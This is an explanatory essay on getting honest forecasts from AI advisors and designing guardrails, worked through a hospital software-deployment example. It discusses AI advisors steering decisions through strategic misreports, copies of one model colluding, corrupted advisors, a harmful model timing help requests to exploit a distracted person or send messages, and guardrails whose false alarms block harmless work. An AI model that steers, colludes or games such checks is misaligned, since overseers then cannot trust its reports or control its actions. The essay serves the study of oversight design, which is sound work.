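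Paying advisors for improving on an earlier forecast gives them another reason to steer the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a hypothetical manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems likelier to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60 percent for the weaker developer and 80 percent for the stronger. An advisor who knows that the weaker developer's chance is 70 percent earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will still hire the stronger one. If the advisor also understates the stronger developer's chance, putting it below 70 percent, the manager hires the weaker one and pays the advisor for correcting the weaker one's forecast.

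An AI advisor could end up steering decisions without anyone intending it. Training a model to predict past events does not directly reward steering, because the forecasts cannot change the past. Hudson suggests that a model might still learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, or that competition between models might favour those that steer. For example, if the hospital keeps the advisors with the best Brier scores, it will tend to keep those that happened to push it towards predictable actions.

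Othman and Sandholm proved that if the overseer always takes the action with the most attractive forecast, no symmetric score makes honesty a single advisor's best policy in every situation. A score is symmetric if it does not depend on which outcomes the overseer likes, and the Brier and log scores are both symmetric.

### Two partial escapes

One solution is to choose the action partly at random and divide the advisor's score by the probability that the action taken would be chosen, as in the earlier example of the hospitals that deployed in one doubtful case out of five. In 2011 Chen and colleagues proved that this makes honest reporting the advisor's best strategy again if every action has some chance of being chosen. The advisor's expected total is then the sum of its expected scores for X and Y, whichever action its report favors. An honest report gives −0.69 − 0.56, or about −1.26.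 Claiming 0.2 for X lowers the total to −1.48.

Every action must have some chance of being selected in the draw, because otherwise the advisor's score cannot depend on whether it told the truth about that action. The overseer must therefore sometimes take an action that it expects to be worse. If an action has a 1 percent chance, its score is multiplied by 100, and the largest possible score grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Hudson adds that very small chances would require enormous amounts of training data. Few overseers could credibly promise to carry out a catastrophic action if a random draw selected it.

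The other solution is to pay advisors for results. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that an overseer can get the best action by letting the advisor choose it and paying the advisor in proportion to the value of the outcome. If the payment equaled the hospital's own payoff, an advisor who puts the risk at 0.04 would expect 5.6 from recommending deployment and 0 from recommending the old software, the same as the hospital would expect at that risk.

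This method requires a value for every outcome, which is easy with two outcomes but often hard with more. Hudson warns that it can also fail if the outcome changes the overseer's values or the overseer's ability to report them honestly. The hospital would also receive a recommendation without any probabilities. To get one, it could commit to the recommendation and then ask a different advisor, rewarded only for accuracy, to forecast the result, since that advisor could no longer influence the decision.

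### Scoring advisors against each other

Hudson's own solution needs at least two advisors, but the overseer only has to know which forecasts it prefers. It has four steps:

1. Each advisor predicts the outcomes of every action.
2. For each action, the overseer believes the most favourable forecast.
3. The overseer takes the action that now looks best.
4. After the outcome, each advisor receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others.

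With two advisors, D and E, D's final score is

S(D) = s(D's forecast) − s(E's forecast),

where s is a strictly proper, symmetric score for the action taken, such as the log score. E's final score is the same number with the opposite sign, so the two always sum to zero. An easily predictable action improves both accuracy scores equally, and the subtraction removes the benefit.

Suppose D and E both know the true probabilities in Othman and Sandholm's example.

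| Reports | Action taken | D's expected score | E's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | X | 0 | 0 |
| D says 0.2 for X, E is honest | X | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Both say 0.2 for X | Y | 0 | 0 |
| D says 0.6 for Y, E is honest | Y | −0.25 | +0.25 |

If both advisors understate how well X would turn out, either can gain 0.22 by telling the truth about it, because the overseer will believe the more favourable forecast and take X. If both exaggerate Y to 0.6, either can gain 0.25 by correcting its own forecast. The overseer still takes Y because it believes the other advisor, who then loses. In an equilibrium, no advisor can gain by changing only its own reports. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the overseer takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it.

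Consulting two advisors is not enough to make them honest without this subtraction. If D and E received ordinary log scores, each would expect −0.56 when both talked X down. An advisor that revealed the truth about X would expect −0.69, so neither would want to reveal it. Hudson also proves that zero-sum scores are the only symmetric scores that can give advisors this incentive to be honest, so an overseer is unlikely to create it by accident.

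Hudson tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained with ordinary scores became more accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the value the decision-maker obtained stopped rising. With zero-sum scores, both accuracy and value kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a model had already learned. It worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model, and this setup was more effective than taking away the reward for steering. The environment was far simpler than a real decision, and Hudson names tests with real data as a next step.

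### Whose forecast should the overseer believe?

Believing the most favourable forecast does no harm in Hudson's equilibria, because no advisor there makes the best action look worse than it is or any other action look better than the best one. But the rule seems reckless when advisors disagree, as A and C do, because the most favourable forecast may simply contain the largest error. The hospital would deploy because of A's forecast of 0.02 and ignore C's warning.

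With exactly two advisors, Hudson proves that the overseer can average the forecasts instead, provided it compares actions by expected value. If one advisor makes the best action look worse than it is, the other can still get that action chosen by forecasting it honestly and making the alternatives look worse too. The overseer never scores the forecasts for the alternatives, because it does not take those actions.

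When an overseer averages forecasts from three advisors, one advisor may be unable to get the best action chosen. Suppose X has a 0.9 chance of working and Y a 0.8 chance, but all three advisors report 0.1 for X and 0.8 for Y. If one of them switches to 0.9 for X and 0 for Y, the averages become 0.37 for X and 0.53 for Y. The overseer still chooses Y because of the other two advisors' false reports about X. With two advisors, the same switch would give averages of 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, and the overseer would choose X.

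The hospital has three advisors, so it would need a modified rule. Hudson proves that averaging works for larger groups if the overseer occasionally leaves out one advisor at random. Picking one advisor at random and following its forecasts works too.

Hudson's result would fail if the overseer believed the least favourable forecast, as a cautious overseer might prefer to do. Suppose D and E both think the new software has a 0.04 risk of serious failure, but D reports 0.50. If the hospital believes the more favourable forecast, it deploys the software, and D's expected Brier score is 0.21 worse than E's. If it believes the less favourable one, it keeps the old software and never scores D's false alarm. E's honest report of 0.04 cannot get the software deployed, so E gains nothing by exposing D.

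Honest reporting is still an equilibrium under the cautious rule, but so is the false alarm, and even a slight preference for the old software is enough for D to raise it. A guardrail that blocks an action whenever any predictor warns against it has the same weakness. It may still be the right choice if a missed warning could be catastrophic, but the overseer cannot rely on scores to keep the warnings honest. The overseer can instead score the claims behind the warnings. If D bases its warning on lost bookings, for example, the hospital can ask D to forecast the result of the trial copy, which the hospital can run without deploying the new software.

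### What zero-sum scores leave unsolved

Hudson's guarantee of honesty is weaker for actions the overseer does not take, because an advisor gains nothing from either lying or being accurate about them. Competition limits the errors somewhat. If D's forecast for Y is bad enough, E can make Y look just attractive enough for the overseer to take it, and then beat D's score. The overseer can strengthen the incentive to be accurate by choosing at random among the actions it would be willing to take. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require giving a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen.

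Advisors can still steer the decision when the actions are described vaguely. "Deploy" could mean switching every ward overnight or one ward a week, and an advisor's forecast might influence which one the hospital chooses. The hospital could list detailed plans, but there may be hundreds to compare. Hudson shows that the hospital can divide the list in half, ask for forecasts conditional on choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat. A list of 1,000 plans takes about ten rounds. It would be faster to ask an advisor which plan the hospital will end up choosing, then compare that plan with all the others as a group.

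The most serious limit is the assumption that the advisors have the same information. Suppose the true risk of the new software is 0.15. D knows this, but E believes the risk is 0.50. If both report honestly, the hospital keeps the old software, and if they agree about that software, each expects a score of 0. If D instead reports 0.09, the hospital deploys the new software. D's error adds 0.06², or about 0.004, to its expected Brier score, while E's adds 0.35², or about 0.12. D wins by a wide margin, and the hospital takes an action that loses 6.5 on average. An advisor can therefore beat a rival by steering the overseer towards actions the rival understands badly.

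Small differences in information did not produce dishonesty in Hudson's experiment, but the difference between A and C is large. Giving both advisors the complete file would reduce it. Two copies of one model would have nearly the same information, but they would also share most of their errors.

The hospital could consult two copies of each advisor, score each copy only against the other, and then pool the forecasts of the different advisors. If one copy reports honestly, the other's expected score is at most 0 whatever the hospital decides, so honesty is an equilibrium. Hudson's theorems do not rule out worse equilibria under this arrangement.

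### Asking advisors which outcomes matter

An honest forecast can still mislead if the overseer asks about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives an example in which an overseer chooses between old and new software, with four possible results.

| Outcome | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
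| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Expected value | | 7.60 | 7.45 |

The overseer should keep the old software. If it merges the two kinds of success and values them at 9.5, the old software still scores higher, by 7.90 to 7.38. If it also merges the two kinds of failure and values them at 2.5, the new software scores higher, by 7.75 to 7.40, because the merged category ignores that most of the new software's failures would be major. A hospital that asks only whether software "works" or "fails" could choose the wrong software for this reason.

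The overseer wants an advisor to report the shortest list of outcomes that is safe to use. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get this from a single advisor. Sometimes a single catch-all outcome is enough, so the score must reward the advisor for reporting it. But the advisor can then also report it when it leaves out important details. Because the overseer sees only what happens after the action it takes, it cannot tell that another action would have been better.

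Their "second opinion" mechanism uses two advisors. A proposer submits a list of outcomes, and a checker may split any of them into finer ones. Each list has a simplicity score between 0 and 1. The proposer receives twice its own list's score, minus the final list's score. If the checker's changes alter the overseer's decision, the proposer also loses 4 points. This game is also zero-sum, so the checker receives the negative of the proposer's total.

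Suppose the simplicity scores are 0.75 for two outcomes, 0.5 for three and 0.25 for four. If the proposer offers only "works" and "fails", the checker can split the failures and change the decision from new software to old. The proposer ends up with

2 × 0.75 − 0.5 − 4 = −3.

If the proposer lists "success", "minor failure" and "major failure", splitting these outcomes further doesn't change the decision, so the checker does best by leaving the list alone. The proposer then gets 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, whereas a full list of four would get it only 0.25. The proposer's best list is therefore the shortest one for which added detail wouldn't change the decision.

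In another version, the proposer can answer the checker with further splits that change the decision back. This produces the shortest list that leads to the decision the overseer would make with full information. In the software example, that list is a single outcome, "something happens", which makes the two options look equally good. The overseer keeps the old software when there is a tie, so the decision is correct, but the overseer learns nothing. The second-opinion version is therefore better for an overseer who wants to understand the choice.

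Both versions assume that the advisors already share a set of probabilities. When the advisors must also supply the probabilities, Hudson and colleagues add zero-sum accuracy scores. The advisors can only divide outcomes, so they have less room for misleading arguments than debaters do.

#### Tests with images and code

In a first experiment, a model learned to show a judge about 35 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, and the judge identified more than 98 percent of the digits correctly. But when Hudson and colleagues checked sets of revealed pixels from this kind of training, only 41 percent were stable. In the rest, adding up to 32 well-chosen pixels changed the judge's view substantially, or that view already differed from the one it formed on seeing the whole image. Stricter training raised the stable share to 91 percent, with about 72 pixels revealed per image. The mechanism's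 theoretical guarantee therefore did not hold under ordinary training.

A second experiment was closer to an overseer's problem. Claude Opus 5 saw a programming task with two faulty solutions and wrote tests to show which was better. Claude Sonnet 5 then chose between the solutions using only the test results. When the instructions only asked for tests, Opus 5 wrote nearly 14 on average. Insistent requests for brevity reduced this to just under 2 but made the tests less useful to Sonnet 5. Instructions that described the scoring mechanism led to better choices from fewer tests than the ordinary instructions did. One such prompt produced about 2.5 tests and led to the right choice 86 percent of the time. No checker took part, so the improvement came from telling the model about the incentive.

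Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open-weight models with the mechanism's rewards. Six learned to write fewer tests. The average for IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, for example, fell from 5.2 to 2.5. Some of the shorter sets of tests may have left out useful information, because the judge's accuracy dropped for seven of the eight models, although only one drop was statistically significant.

The hospital could try the prompting version without any training. It could ask A for the shortest list of outcomes that matter to the decision, and tell A that C will look for a missing distinction that would change the decision.

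### Advisors with a stake in the decision

These scoring methods assume that advisors care only about their scores. If the software vendor supplies advisor B, B may also gain from the deployment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or move it to a banquet hall, depending on a weather forecast from a relative of the hall's owner.

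Suppose the mayor moves indoors if the forecast chance of rain is above 0.4, while the forecaster believes it is 0.3. An honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21, and a forecast just above 0.4 has one of about 0.22. But if the forecaster values the move indoors at 0.05 on the same scale, the net penalty for the higher forecast falls to about 0.17, so the forecaster does better by lying.

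Boutilier proposes subtracting from the forecaster's payment whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The lie then costs the forecaster 0.22 again, so honesty is better. The mayor can keep the threshold of 0.4 secret but must promise that the payment will take account of the decision. Secrecy alone would reduce the temptation to lie but not remove it.

The adjustment can be expensive, because a forecaster who expects to lose by taking part may refuse. To make taking part always worthwhile, the mayor may have to offer as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little stake in the decision, share the decision-maker's interests, or can be required to answer. An overseer can usually require an AI advisor to answer but may not know what the advisor stands to gain.

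Even an estimate of the expert's stake limits the incentive to lie. Boutilier proves that if the decision-maker knows each of the expert's possible gains to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. With the Brier score, misreporting a probability by d lowers the expert's expected payment by d², so if lying can gain at most 0.01, the expert will misreport by at most 0.1. Multiplying the accuracy payments by 100 reduces that limit to 0.01. An error of 0.01 near the break-even point would leave the hospital about 1.1 worse off.

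However, everyone sees whether it rains no matter where the mayor holds the ceremony, whereas the hospital never learns whether software it rejected would have failed. The hospital would therefore have to prevent steering as well as correct for B's stake.

Zero-sum scores cannot do both. If B believes the risk is 0.15 and reports 0.09, B's expected Brier score worsens by only 0.004. Even a small stake in deployment would outweigh that loss, and if the hospital believes the most favourable forecast, B alone can get the software deployed. Because this rule protects the hospital from false alarms by leaving it open to false reassurance, the hospital should not apply it to an advisor with a stake in deployment.

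### Collusion and corrupted advisors

Zero-sum scores give advisors no reason to collude to raise their scores, because one advisor's gain is the other's loss. Hudson and colleagues chose zero-sum scoring for the second-opinion mechanism partly for this reason. But two advisors that both want deployment could agree to report a probability of 0.02 when they believe it is 0.15. Separate Brier scores would penalize both advisors for this, while zero-sum scores would give both 0.

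Each would have an incentive to break the agreement. If D reports 0.15 while E reports 0.02, the hospital still deploys, and D's expected Brier score is better than E's by 0.13², or about 0.017. Two copies of the same model might keep the agreement anyway, since each could expect the other to reason as it does. An overseer who pairs copies to equalize their information therefore raises the risk of collusion.

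An attacker might also control some advisors, and no scoring rule will make those honest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask how to combine reports when up to k experts may be corrupt. They assume that the corrupt experts know the truth, can see the honest reports, and can coordinate. They also assume that the honest experts are equally accurate and that every report is either "high" or "low". Their answer is to discard the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest.

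Guo and Kong prove that this truncated mean has the smallest worst-case regret under absolute error, as long as the share of corrupt experts is not too large. Regret here is the extra error compared with somebody who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. This regret depends on the share of corrupt experts, not their number, so adding advisors does not help if the same fraction is corrupt.

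Suppose ten advisors estimate the probability that a hospital's new software will fail seriously. Seven honest advisors say 0.12, and three corrupt ones say 0.01 to get the software deployed. The plain average is 0.087, just below the break-even point, so the hospital deploys it. If the hospital instead discards the three highest and three lowest forecasts, the remaining four are all 0.12, and it keeps the old software.

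Guo and Kong's proof does not cover freely chosen probabilities like these. When they allowed more kinds of reports and more kinds of relationships between the experts' information, they found that a small group of corrupt experts could do serious damage. Trimming limits how far an extreme forecast can pull the average, but corrupt advisors can still shift it with forecasts that look ordinary.

Trimming also discards honest warnings. With A, B and C and k = 1, only B's forecast of 0.04 remains, so the hospital deploys. Trimming removes C's 0.30 whether C is corrupt or is the only advisor that accounted for the move to a new database. The hospital should therefore check C's reasons before it trims.

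The right value of k is the number of advisors that one attack could corrupt at once. If A and B are the same model under two names, k is 2, and trimming would discard all three forecasts. The hospital would need at least five advisors, with no single attack able to corrupt more than two of them.

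## When should the overseer suspend judgement, and what should happen then?

The hospital may share documents, check records and correct for shared errors, and still have no good reason to prefer A's forecast of 0.02 to C's 0.30. It can then suspend judgement, which means declining to settle on one probability, and either keep a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.02 to 0.30, or look for more evidence. Suspending judgement matters only if the set includes values both above and below the break-even probability of 0.091.

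### Why keep a set of probabilities?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. You know the first is fair and have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but you know nothing about the second. A single probability of heads would be 0.5 for both, so it wouldn't show how much better your evidence is about the first coin. A set of probabilities can represent the first as exactly 0.5 and the second as anything from 0 to 1.

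Sometimes even a probability of 0.5 seems arbitrary. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Weirich argues in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that neither assigning a number nor reflecting further can make up for missing information.

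Averaging the advisors' forecasts hides the same difference. The hospital gets 0.12 from forecasts of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, but it would also get 0.12 if all three advisors forecast 0.12. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) shows why this matters in hurricane insurance. A leading modelling firm averages 13 models, some of which contradict each other. Some allow for the Atlantic returning to a cooler phase with fewer hurricanes. Others treat the last such phase as mainly the result of volcanic particles in the air and predict no return.

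We cannot tell from past accuracy which models deserve more weight, because there are at most 120 years of usable records. British regulators want insurers to be safe against losses expected only once in 200 years. Some insurers distrust the average enough to multiply it by a safety factor, but managers choose that factor without any principled method. Roussos and colleagues conclude that an average is reliable only when uncertainty is small, data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar weights.

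#### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would answer that the hospital still has to deploy the new software or keep the old one. Either way, it acts as though the probability of failure were above or below 0.091.

The Bayesian can also represent weak evidence without a set of probabilities. Suppose one hospital has seen thousands of similar launches, of which 12 percent failed. Another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the failure rate is 3 percent and a one-third chance that it is 30 percent. Both put the probability of failure at 0.12, and both keep the old software today. A few clean launches would quickly lower the second hospital's estimate but barely change the first's, a stability that philosophers call resilience.

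The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience cannot explain why someone would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown one. Whether that preference is rational is part of the dispute. The Bayesian reply is convincing if the hospital can defend weights such as two-thirds and one-third, but a set of probabilities is more useful if the hospital cannot defend any particular weights.

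Elga also argued that using sets of probabilities leads to bad choices. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin you know nothing about. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Together they pay 5 however the coin lands, so refusing both seems irrational. But each bet alone has an expected value anywhere between −10 and 15, so a person with a set of probabilities could refuse both.

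Elga claimed that no decision rule for sets could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler and others pointed to a rule that does, and Elga acknowledged it in an erratum. Other philosophers think refusing both bets can be acceptable. An overseer can avoid the problem by judging linked decisions as one plan. Accepting both bets yields at least +5, which is better than the 0 from refusing them.

### Rules for deciding with a set

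Suppose the hospital's third option is to deploy the new software permanently on half the wards. This halves both the gain and the loss, and running two systems reduces the value by 1. The option's expected value is therefore 4 − 55p, where p is the probability of serious failure.

| Action | If p = 0.02 | If p = 0.04 | If p = 0.30 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere | +7.8 | +5.6 | −23.0 | −23.0 |
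| Deploy on half the wards | +2.9 | +1.8 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Keep the old software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the main rules for such cases. One rule, associated with Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, is to choose the action whose worst-case expected value is highest. Under this rule, the hospital would keep the old software, because 0 is better than −12.5 or −23.

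This rule depends only on the most pessimistic forecast. If A lowered its forecast to 0.0001, the decision would stay the same, but if only C had misread the question, C's mistake would determine the decision. The rule can also leave false alarms unpenalised, because the hospital never tests a warning it acts on.

Isaac Levi's rule permits any action that is best under at least one probability in the set. The hospital may deploy everywhere, which is best at 0.02, or keep the old software, which is best at 0.30. It may not deploy in only half the wards, because that is not best at any value of p.

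A more permissive rule, maximality, excludes an action only if some other action beats it under every probability in the set. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes this rule as a natural extension of maximizing expected value. Maximality permits all three actions here. Deploying in half the wards beats keeping the old software if A is right and beats deploying everywhere if C is right, so neither alternative excludes it.

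Troffaes notes that Levi's rule and maximality permit fewer actions as the set of probabilities shrinks, so an overseer can see how far the evidence settles the choice. The worst-case rule usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance. That makes it easier to follow, but an overseer who sees only the selected action cannot tell a well-supported decision from a guess. Under Levi's rule, the hospital would know that its evidence had not settled the choice and that it needed another basis for choosing, such as which action it could undo.

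### Letting the stakes set the size of the set

The worst-case rule can make an overseer far too cautious if the set is wide, and reckless if it is narrow. Hill (2018) defends a way to choose the width, in which the decision-maker's confidence in a belief helps determine how to act on it. Roussos and colleagues apply this approach to collections of models.

The decision-maker first arranges claims about the probability from precise to vague. Nobody can be more confident that a contestant's chance of winning is 0.42 than that it is between 0.3 and 0.5, because the second claim includes the first. The stakes then determine how much confidence the decision requires, so a minor decision can rely on a precise claim, while a major one needs a vaguer claim.

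Suppose the hospital's most precise estimate is the log-odds average of 0.067. The four pooling rules it tried gave results from 0.04 to 0.12, and the advisors' forecasts range from 0.02 to 0.30.

| Confidence required | Set of probabilities | Worst-case value of deploying at the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.067 | +2.7 |
| Medium | 0.04 to 0.12 | −3.2 |
| High | 0.02 to 0.30 | −23.0 |

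If only one small clinic were deploying the software, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 10, low confidence might be enough, and the clinic would deploy with an expected value of about +0.3. For the whole hospital, the gain and loss are ten times larger. If these higher stakes require medium confidence, the hospital would keep the old software. Maximizing ordinary expected value would lead to the same action in both cases, because the break-even probability of the loss is 0.091 in each.

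This creates a loophole, because if ten clinics each decide separately, all ten will deploy and together take the risk that the hospital would have refused. The overseer should therefore judge the stakes of the whole programme, not of each step.

New evidence can narrow the set without changing the best estimate. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment*, which extends this approach, notes that data about frequent, mild events can make experts more confident in a model while their estimate stays the same. For the hospital, results from several trial copies of the bookings could have this effect.

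### A guardrail that listens to the most alarming plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use worst-case reasoning to design an AI guardrail. They imagine a committee whose members all hold theories that fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

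The difficulty is that somebody can nearly always invent a theory under which an action is disastrous. The guardrail therefore considers only theories that are plausible enough. It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories by their updated probabilities and keeps a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it).

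The plausibility cutoff, α, is a number between 0 and 1. The harm threshold is the highest probability of harm that the overseer will accept. The guardrail blocks an action if the probability of harm is above the harm threshold under any theory that passes the plausibility cutoff.

Suppose the hospital treats its advisors' views as three theories and sets the second threshold at 0.091.

| Theory | Probability that it is right | Running total | Share of running total | Probability of failure |
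|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| B's | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| C's | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With α at 0.2, only A's and B's theories pass. The highest probability of failure among them is 0.04, so the guardrail allows deployment. With α at 0.05, C's theory passes too, the highest probability becomes 0.30, and the guardrail blocks deployment. A weighted average of all three probabilities would be 0.054, low enough to allow deployment.

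#### The guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. If the true theory's current probability is q, then 1/q does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that 1/q ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least a fraction δ of its prior probability. That keeps it above α, and since all the probabilities sum to 1, it always passes the plausibility test. The highest probability of harm on the list is then at least the true probability of harm.

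The guarantee can require a very low cutoff. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.10 and the overseer wants 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.005. With a million equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00000005, and many alarming theories may then pass the cutoff. The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list. Three AI advisors do not provide a complete list of theories, so the hospital would have no guarantee if all three had overlooked the same possible software failure.

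#### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a different average reward, which the agent had to learn by playing. If a single reward exceeded a certain level, the machine exploded and the game ended, so arms with high average rewards were also dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

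The guardrail rejected nearly every action when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, and it rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were common. At middle values it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method in practice.

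The second threshold also mattered. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted risks of up to 0.1 per turn. An agent that took a risk of 0.1 on each of 25 turns would have a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit the guardrail's overcaution and how to search efficiently for the most alarming plausible theory. Another is that the agent might learn to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

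#### Later work

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* relies on a conservative threshold and a single predictor trained to average over theories. It no longer searches for the most alarming theory.

The paper also distinguishes the limit for a single output from the limit for the system's whole period of use, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If each approved action independently has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a hundred of them have a 39 percent chance of causing at least one. The paper suggests a risk budget that the system uses up as it acts, but leaves the details to future work.

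*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) applies caution to the agent itself. The agent normally follows a policy that seeks the highest reward, but that policy loses control when the agent's estimate of its future reward falls below a set level. The paper proves that a sufficiently short computer program could single out the moments when this happens, and treats this as a sign of "unknown unknowns".

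### Acting only on consensus

A guardrail that blocks an action leaves open what to do instead. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes asking a person. Its system learns to imitate that person rather than to predict consequences, and hands the decision back to them whenever its leading models of them disagree.

The system chooses its leading models with the same test of plausibility as the Bayesian guardrail. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives. Suppose three models predict what the hospital's manager would do:

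| Model of the manager | Deploy | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest probability | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The system deploys with probability 0.1, keeps the old software with probability 0.3, and asks the manager with the remaining probability of 0.6. If all three models had agreed exactly, the lowest probabilities would have summed to 1 and the system would not have asked.

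Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely under the system, although the upper bound on its probability under the system falls much more slowly than its probability under the person. These results require the person and the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. As with the guardrail, the true model must also be on the list and the designer must choose a suitable α.

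The paper illustrates the method with a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The system considered about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4 percent of those steps.

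The theorem about requests guarantees far less than this result shows. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and for the travel agency that limit is about 2 × 10^50 if all the models start out equally plausible. No one could have predicted the system's good performance from the theorem.

#### Can a bad model exploit the request?

If one of the leading models has a harmful goal, it cannot make the system take an action to which the other models assign zero probability, but it can trigger a request for help at any time by disagreeing with them. It might do this when the person is distracted, or use the timing of requests to send a message.

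One reply is that the system gains little by asking for help at a bad moment, because it learns to imitate what a person does when called on at short notice. If a distracted driver would crash after taking over, an accurate imitation of that driver would crash too, whether or not the system asked the driver to take over. The designer can reduce this danger by warning the person a few moments before they may have to act.

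The other reply is that a bad model loses influence each time it causes a false disagreement. When the person acts as the other models predicted, the bad model becomes less plausible. If it assigned zero probability to what the person did, the system discards it immediately, so it can cause only one false disagreement.

A subtler model could trigger more requests. If it gives a probability of 0.01 to an action that the others put at 0.9, it nearly always triggers a request, and its plausibility then falls by a factor of 90. With the α of 10^−14 that Cohen and colleagues used for the travel agency, a model that started out as plausible as the leading one could trigger about eight requests this way before it dropped out. With a low α, the system is less likely to discard the true model, but it also keeps bad models for longer.

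Eight badly timed requests may be harmless, and random requests from the system would make any message harder to read. The more serious problem arises if no model on the list is exactly right. A harmless model might then drop in the ranking because it failed to predict something trivial, leaving only harmful models at the top. Those models could agree on a harmful action, and the system would take it without asking anyone. Adding models reduces this risk, but each one requires more computation, and models from the same training process may share the same flaw.

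### The cost of caution

A rule that lets any advisor veto an action becomes stricter with every advisor the overseer adds. If each of ten independent advisors raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless actions, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

The overseer would block 40 percent of harmless actions. With 50 advisors, it would block 92 percent. If the advisors always made the same errors, the figure would stay at 5 percent, but the extra advisors would catch no additional dangers.

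Requiring a second warning helps a lot. Suppose 10 percent of launches would fail badly, and each advisor independently gives a warning for 70 percent of those. With the hospital's payoffs, the results would be as follows.

| Warnings needed to block | Harmless launches blocked | Bad launches allowed | Average value per proposed launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0006% | +5.4 |
| 2 | 8.6% | 0.014% | +8.2 |
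| 3 | 1.2% | 0.16% | +8.9 |

The single veto would be better than the two-warning rule only if the loss from a failure exceeded about 200,000, or 20,000 times the gain from success. Some AI actions might cause that much harm, but scheduling software will not. The table also assumes that the advisors' errors are independent. If the advisors tend to miss the same bad launches, more of those launches will go ahead under all three rules.

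A rule can get a high safety score while blocking many harmless launches. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a guardrail may earn a statistical certificate of safety by blocking everything. Ray adds that once blocking changes what an AI agent proposes next, tests without blocking may not show the true balance between false alarms and missed dangers. The hospital should therefore count both the harmless launches a rule would have blocked and the failures it would have prevented.

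#### When doing nothing is dangerous

Blocking an action is safe only if what happens instead is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that withholding a prediction is the cautious choice, and says that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

Suppose the vendor stops supporting the hospital's old software. The advisors now put the old software's risk of serious failure between 0.05 and 0.40, and such a failure would also have a value of −100. The worst-case value of keeping it falls from 0 to −40, compared with −23 for deploying the new software. Under the worst-case rule, the hospital should now deploy the new software. A guardrail that blocked any action with a risk above 0.091 would still block deployment and leave the hospital with the more dangerous option.

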